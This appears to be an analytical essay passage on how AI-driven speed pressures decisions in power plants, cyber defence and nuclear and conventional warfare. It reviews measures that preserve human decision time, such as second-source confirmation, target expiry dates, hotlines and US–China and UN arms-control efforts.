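Faster attacks make automatic isolation more attractive, but in a power station each false alarm could stop a turbine. If software checks each of a plant's 500 controllers every hour and wrongly flags a healthy one once in 10,000 checks, it will raise 438 false alarms a year. A person who reviews every alarm can prevent most of the needless shutdowns, but the review gives a real attacker more time.

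Grid relays provide decades of evidence on this dilemma. During the 2003 blackout, some relays disconnected heavily loaded lines because their readings resembled those of a distant fault. The relay on the fourth Ohio line to disconnect worked as designed, although the line had no fault. These disconnections sped up the cascade and left operators less time to understand it. But automatic separation also contained the blackout. Most of New England kept its power after splitting from the failing area because it had enough generation and automatically shed some load.

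Spain had a similar problem in 2025. Some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Each disconnection protected one plant's equipment but made conditions worse for the others. A slower automatic response at each plant might have given the whole grid more time.

Operators may also have a less drastic option, which is to cut a controller's outside connection and leave the machinery running. In the Polish attack, the wind and solar farms kept generating without remote control. At the smaller heat plant, the attackers entered through a device used to communicate with the grid company. Disconnecting that device before 7:00 would probably have stopped the attack without stopping the turbine. This option works only if the equipment can run safely on its own and the intruder has not already changed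 its instructions.

Attackers may also learn to trigger the defence. The National Academies warn that adversaries could exploit automated decisions in security systems. If a false signal can make software isolate a healthy controller, an attacker can cause an outage without taking over the controller.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 showed that fast defence can spread a fault. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows so that it can stop attacks early. That day the company sent out faulty threat-detection data, which crashed the computers that loaded it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already affected about 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, so recovery took days in some organizations.

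The disruption affected hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres, among others. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of network disruption that day at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. CrowdStrike disputed the study because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software.

A staged release would have reduced the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed. But most customers would have gone without the new protection for that hour, which is about twice the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025. The delay would still be worthwhile for most updates, because a single faulty one can disable every customer at once. Fast updates are meant to stop attacks like the one in Poland, where software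 of the same general type as CrowdStrike's stopped the wiper at the large heat plant.

AI adds the risk that a defence will get worse after engineers install it. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for owners of critical infrastructure. The risks it lists include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Drift could matter a great deal for automatic isolation. As pumps wear out or a plant changes its fuel, normal readings move away from those the model learned, and it may begin to flag healthy equipment as suspect. If the software can disconnect that equipment without human approval, operators may not learn of the drift until the plant stops.

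## Measures meant to preserve time, and the evidence that they work

Governments and companies can preserve time for decisions without giving up AI. They can make it safer to wait, stop staff from skipping checks, prevent automated systems from triggering each other, or agree on rules with their rivals. Most of these measures are older than modern AI, so the evidence that they work often comes from another period or another field.

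| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Survivable nuclear forces, no launch on warning | Decades of peacetime use; no test under attack |
| Network segmentation, manual fallback | Real attacks |
| Independent second source | Real false alarms |
| Expiry dates on target data | Argument, plus use in computer security |
| Limits on approvals per reviewer | Argument, plus use in medical laboratories |
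| Interfaces that show uncertainty | Civilian experiments, with mixed results |
| Automatic pauses | Real use in stock markets; argument between states |
| Time and area limits on weapons | Old rules for mines and torpedoes; little public evidence for AI |
| Reversible cyber responses | Mostly argument |
| Hotlines, incident agreements | Real crises |
| Pledges of human control | Argument |

### Making it safer to wait

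A government that can retaliate after an attack has less to lose by waiting. In the earlier example, a single alarm with a 9% chance of being real justified a launch because striking first would save 2,000 in a real attack. The break-even saving is about 1,000. If submarines and robust communications cut the saving to 500, the government should wait, even with the same alarm.

Britain is the clearest practical example of a nuclear power managing without launch on warning. It has done so for decades, although nobody has ever attacked its nuclear force. Submarines carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons, and since 1998 the one on patrol has normally been at several days' notice to fire. Each prime minister also writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

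The main objection to giving up launch on warning is that an enemy could then plan to destroy missiles in their silos. Submarines at sea could still retaliate. This answers the objection well for the United States but less well for a state with few or noisy submarines, and it assumes that a launch order can reach the submarines. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans but to keep the option.

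Infrastructure operators can preserve time by dividing their networks into segments and keeping equipment that people can run by hand. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored power within about six hours, long before the companies had repaired their control systems.

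Segmentation gains less time if managers do not trust it. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office network of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline for about five days, partly because it feared the attack would spread to the controls. Manual operation also needs staff who remember how to do it, and automation gives them less practice. Regular drills would help, but they cost money and interrupt normal work.

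### Keeping checks from disappearing

Requiring an independent second source to confirm a warning has the best record of any measure meant to ensure that warnings are checked. It let officers recognize that the attack warning of November 1979 was false. But an attacker might blind one of the sensors, and a strict rule could then prevent a response to a real attack. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can accept that risk more easily.

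Leaders' distrust of machines may offer some protection for now. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command in which players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. The paper also suggests that people may lose this distrust as they get used to the tools. A rule requiring a second source would still apply even then.

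Expiry dates on target entries would address the problem that the Minab strike exposed. Software would block the release of a planned target if nobody had verified its entry within, say, 90 days. This is stricter than Central Command's new warnings, which staff might be able to dismiss. Checking 5,000 possible targets every 90 days, at half an hour each, would take about 10,000 hours a year, or roughly six full-time analysts. At two hours each, it would take about 23 analysts.

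No public trial has tested expiry dates on targets, but computer security has used expiry dates for decades. Web browsers warn users about sites whose security certificates have expired, even if nothing else is wrong. Expiry dates can do damage when people forget them. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of people in Britain. A military version would need an exception for launchers about to fire, and officers should have to record their reason for using it.

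Limits on approvals per reviewer have a close precedent in cancer screening. After reports that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers, US rules capped the examination of cervical smear slides at 100 per person per day. Computers later began to select the parts of each slide for a person to examine, which made faster work possible. Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when people using such a system examined more than 100 slides a day.

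That evidence is unusually relevant because the task was to review a machine's selections under a heavy workload, but it does not show what the limit for military targets should be. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, a reviewer working ten hours can approve 20 targets, so software that proposes 600 a day needs 30 reviewers. Commanders may object that a limit would slow them down in an emergency. They could train extra reviewers beforehand and exempt immediate self-defence, although a broad exemption would defeat the limit's purpose.

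Experiments on interfaces that show uncertainty have had mixed results. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that displaying an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make their decisions more accurate. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance on AI with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, but people liked these designs least. The participants were choosing ingredients for meals, so a military trial is still needed. A forced delay might endanger an officer under attack.

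### Stopping a chain of machine reactions

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses many times since the five-second one in 2010. In March 2020, steep falls in US share prices triggered four market-wide halts of 15 minutes each, and trading resumed each time. Halts went much worse in China in January 2016, when new rules paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rules. They suspected that traders had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

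States could react in the same way. If two governments agreed that their drones would stop after ten shots, each might try to do as much damage as possible with its ten before the other did. A pause works better if neither side gains much by acting just before it. A state can also program its own weapons to stop and wait for instructions, even without an agreement, but the other side may keep firing.

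Limits on where and how long autonomous weapons may operate reduce the chance that opposing systems will meet. The idea dates from at least 1907, when a Hague convention required torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target and drifting mines to do so within an hour. A 1996 protocol on landmines required at least 90% of mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. These rules show that states can write precise limits into weapons law. An autonomous drone is harder to confine, because an enemy may jam or falsify the signals it uses to navigate.

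Cyber commands could approve some responses in advance and keep others for political leaders. Staff might be free to block traffic or disable an account at once, because they can undo both, but need a minister's permission to damage a foreign network. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, has also proposed attacks that encrypt data instead of destroying it, so that the attacker can later hand over the key. Colonial Pipeline's experience suggests that recovery could be slow, because the company paid its attackers for a decryption tool but found it so slow that staff kept using their own backups. The victim also cannot know at the time that the attacker intends to reverse the attack.

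### What US rules require of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask an operator for further input. If the system's operation changes, for example through machine learning, it must be retested.

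The directive puts few limits on speed. It sets no maximum area or duration and no minimum time for human review, and the US government has described the "appropriate" level of human judgement as flexible. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". Congress must now be told of any waiver. Just Security points out that some weapons that can operate autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of policy. A new order could therefore remove a human decision without changing the hardware.

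The rules may also change soon. The White House ordered a rewrite of them in NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His concerns include friendly fire and the possibility that adversaries might deliberately cause incidents with autonomous weapons (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to be public as of early December.

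Congress has considered writing stronger requirements into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's June draft would require ways to intervene in or stop an attack, as well as records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would help researchers estimate error rates. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

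Requirements also need people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Liang reports that the Pentagon has also proposed cutting its independent testing office's budget by two-thirds.

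### Hotlines and incident agreements

A hotline shortens the time it takes to ask a rival what is happening. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

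India and Pakistan provide a more recent example. India says a Pakistani general telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. on 10 May 2025 and that they agreed to stop fighting from 5 p.m. Reports of violations followed within hours, but the fighting soon ended. American and other diplomats had been pressing both governments, so the telephone line alone did not produce the ceasefire.

The same line did not help in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to publicly acknowledge the mistake. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline therefore helps only if both sides want to use it, and a call may be too slow when a missile is ten minutes away. But a hotline costs very little compared with most military equipment and does not require either side to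 slow its weapons.

Incident agreements prevent some alarms. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep their distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. Naval officers met every year to discuss violations. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become much less frequent since the 1960s and early 1970s. Political relations had also changed, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea despite the agreement.

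Uncrewed vessels would need new rules because the existing ones rely on a captain to interpret signals. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. It could require these systems to recognize a standard warning signal and turn away. The idea remains a proposal, but navies could test the signals together without revealing how their weapons choose targets.

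### What the US–China statement covers

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that he considers this a success because it showed a shared intention, though he would not call it an agreement.

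The joint statement is narrower than the pledge the United States made alone in 2022, which promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" could cover warning and advice. The joint statement mentions only the decision itself, so a president could comply while relying on an AI's assessment that missiles were coming and choosing from options an AI had written.

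Neither text gives the president a minimum amount of time to decide. A leader who has 90 seconds to approve a program's recommendation still makes the decision. The joint statement also doesn't provide for inspections, which would be hard to design because both countries keep their command systems secret. It does rule out an openly automatic launch system, which could make it politically harder for either government to build one. Russia, which inherited Perimetr, was not part of the statement.

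US law is also narrower than the 2022 pledge, which covered "informing" the president's nuclear decisions as well as carrying them out. That pledge was part of a policy review, which a later administration can replace without a vote in Congress. A defence act passed in December 2024 declares that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The 2026 Senate draft would go further and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that it would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

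### The Geneva talks

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) finds no global treaty on military AI, only several overlapping sets of non-binding principles. The United States launched one set in 2023, and by November 2024 58 states had endorsed it, not including China or Russia.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that the text grew weaker overnight. A majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was dropped. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but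 the outcome is the same in both accounts.

The talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any country can block a treaty. States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join. Even a strong treaty would probably not cover most of the software that ranks targets or advises leaders, because a person still makes the final choice.

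### Does the slower side lose?

The most serious objection to all these measures is that a side that slows down may lose to one that does not. This objection holds when delay would do a lot of damage and a mistaken action would do little. In the table, the first loss is the probability of a false alarm times the damage from acting on it. The second is the probability that the threat is real times the damage from delaying. The values are invented, and the check is assumed to show whether the threat is real.

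| Decision | Chance the threat or target is real | Cost of a mistake | Cost of delay if real | Expected loss: act now | Expected loss: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | 10% | 1 | 50 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Intercept a missile far from civilian aircraft | 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Launch nuclear weapons, with secure forces | 9% | 1,000 | 100 | 910 | 9 |
| Strike a fixed target from a planned list | 99% | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

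Whether a fast response is worth more than a short check depends on the setting. A missile defence crew that stops for a discussion may lose the ship, and a security team that waits for a meeting may lose the network. But a check may be worth more when airliners share the sky with the missiles, because a mistake can kill hundreds of people, or when a computer runs a turbine, because isolating it can cause an outage.

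The objection that a state must match its enemy's speed is weakest for nuclear retaliation with secure forces. An enemy with software twice as fast still cannot destroy submarines it has not found, so matching its speed gains little. McGuire, the former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that a blanket ban on fully autonomous weapons is probably not militarily viable. But he said he could accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems, because they might add only marginal military value.

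Conventional war falls in between. A mobile missile launcher may move within minutes, so the side that checks more slowly will miss some targets. A building will still be there tomorrow, and checking is the better choice in the last row of the table even though 99% of such targets are valid. Staff can also do much of the checking before a war by updating no-strike lists and renewing target entries. This does not delay strikes, but a government has to pay for it in peacetime.
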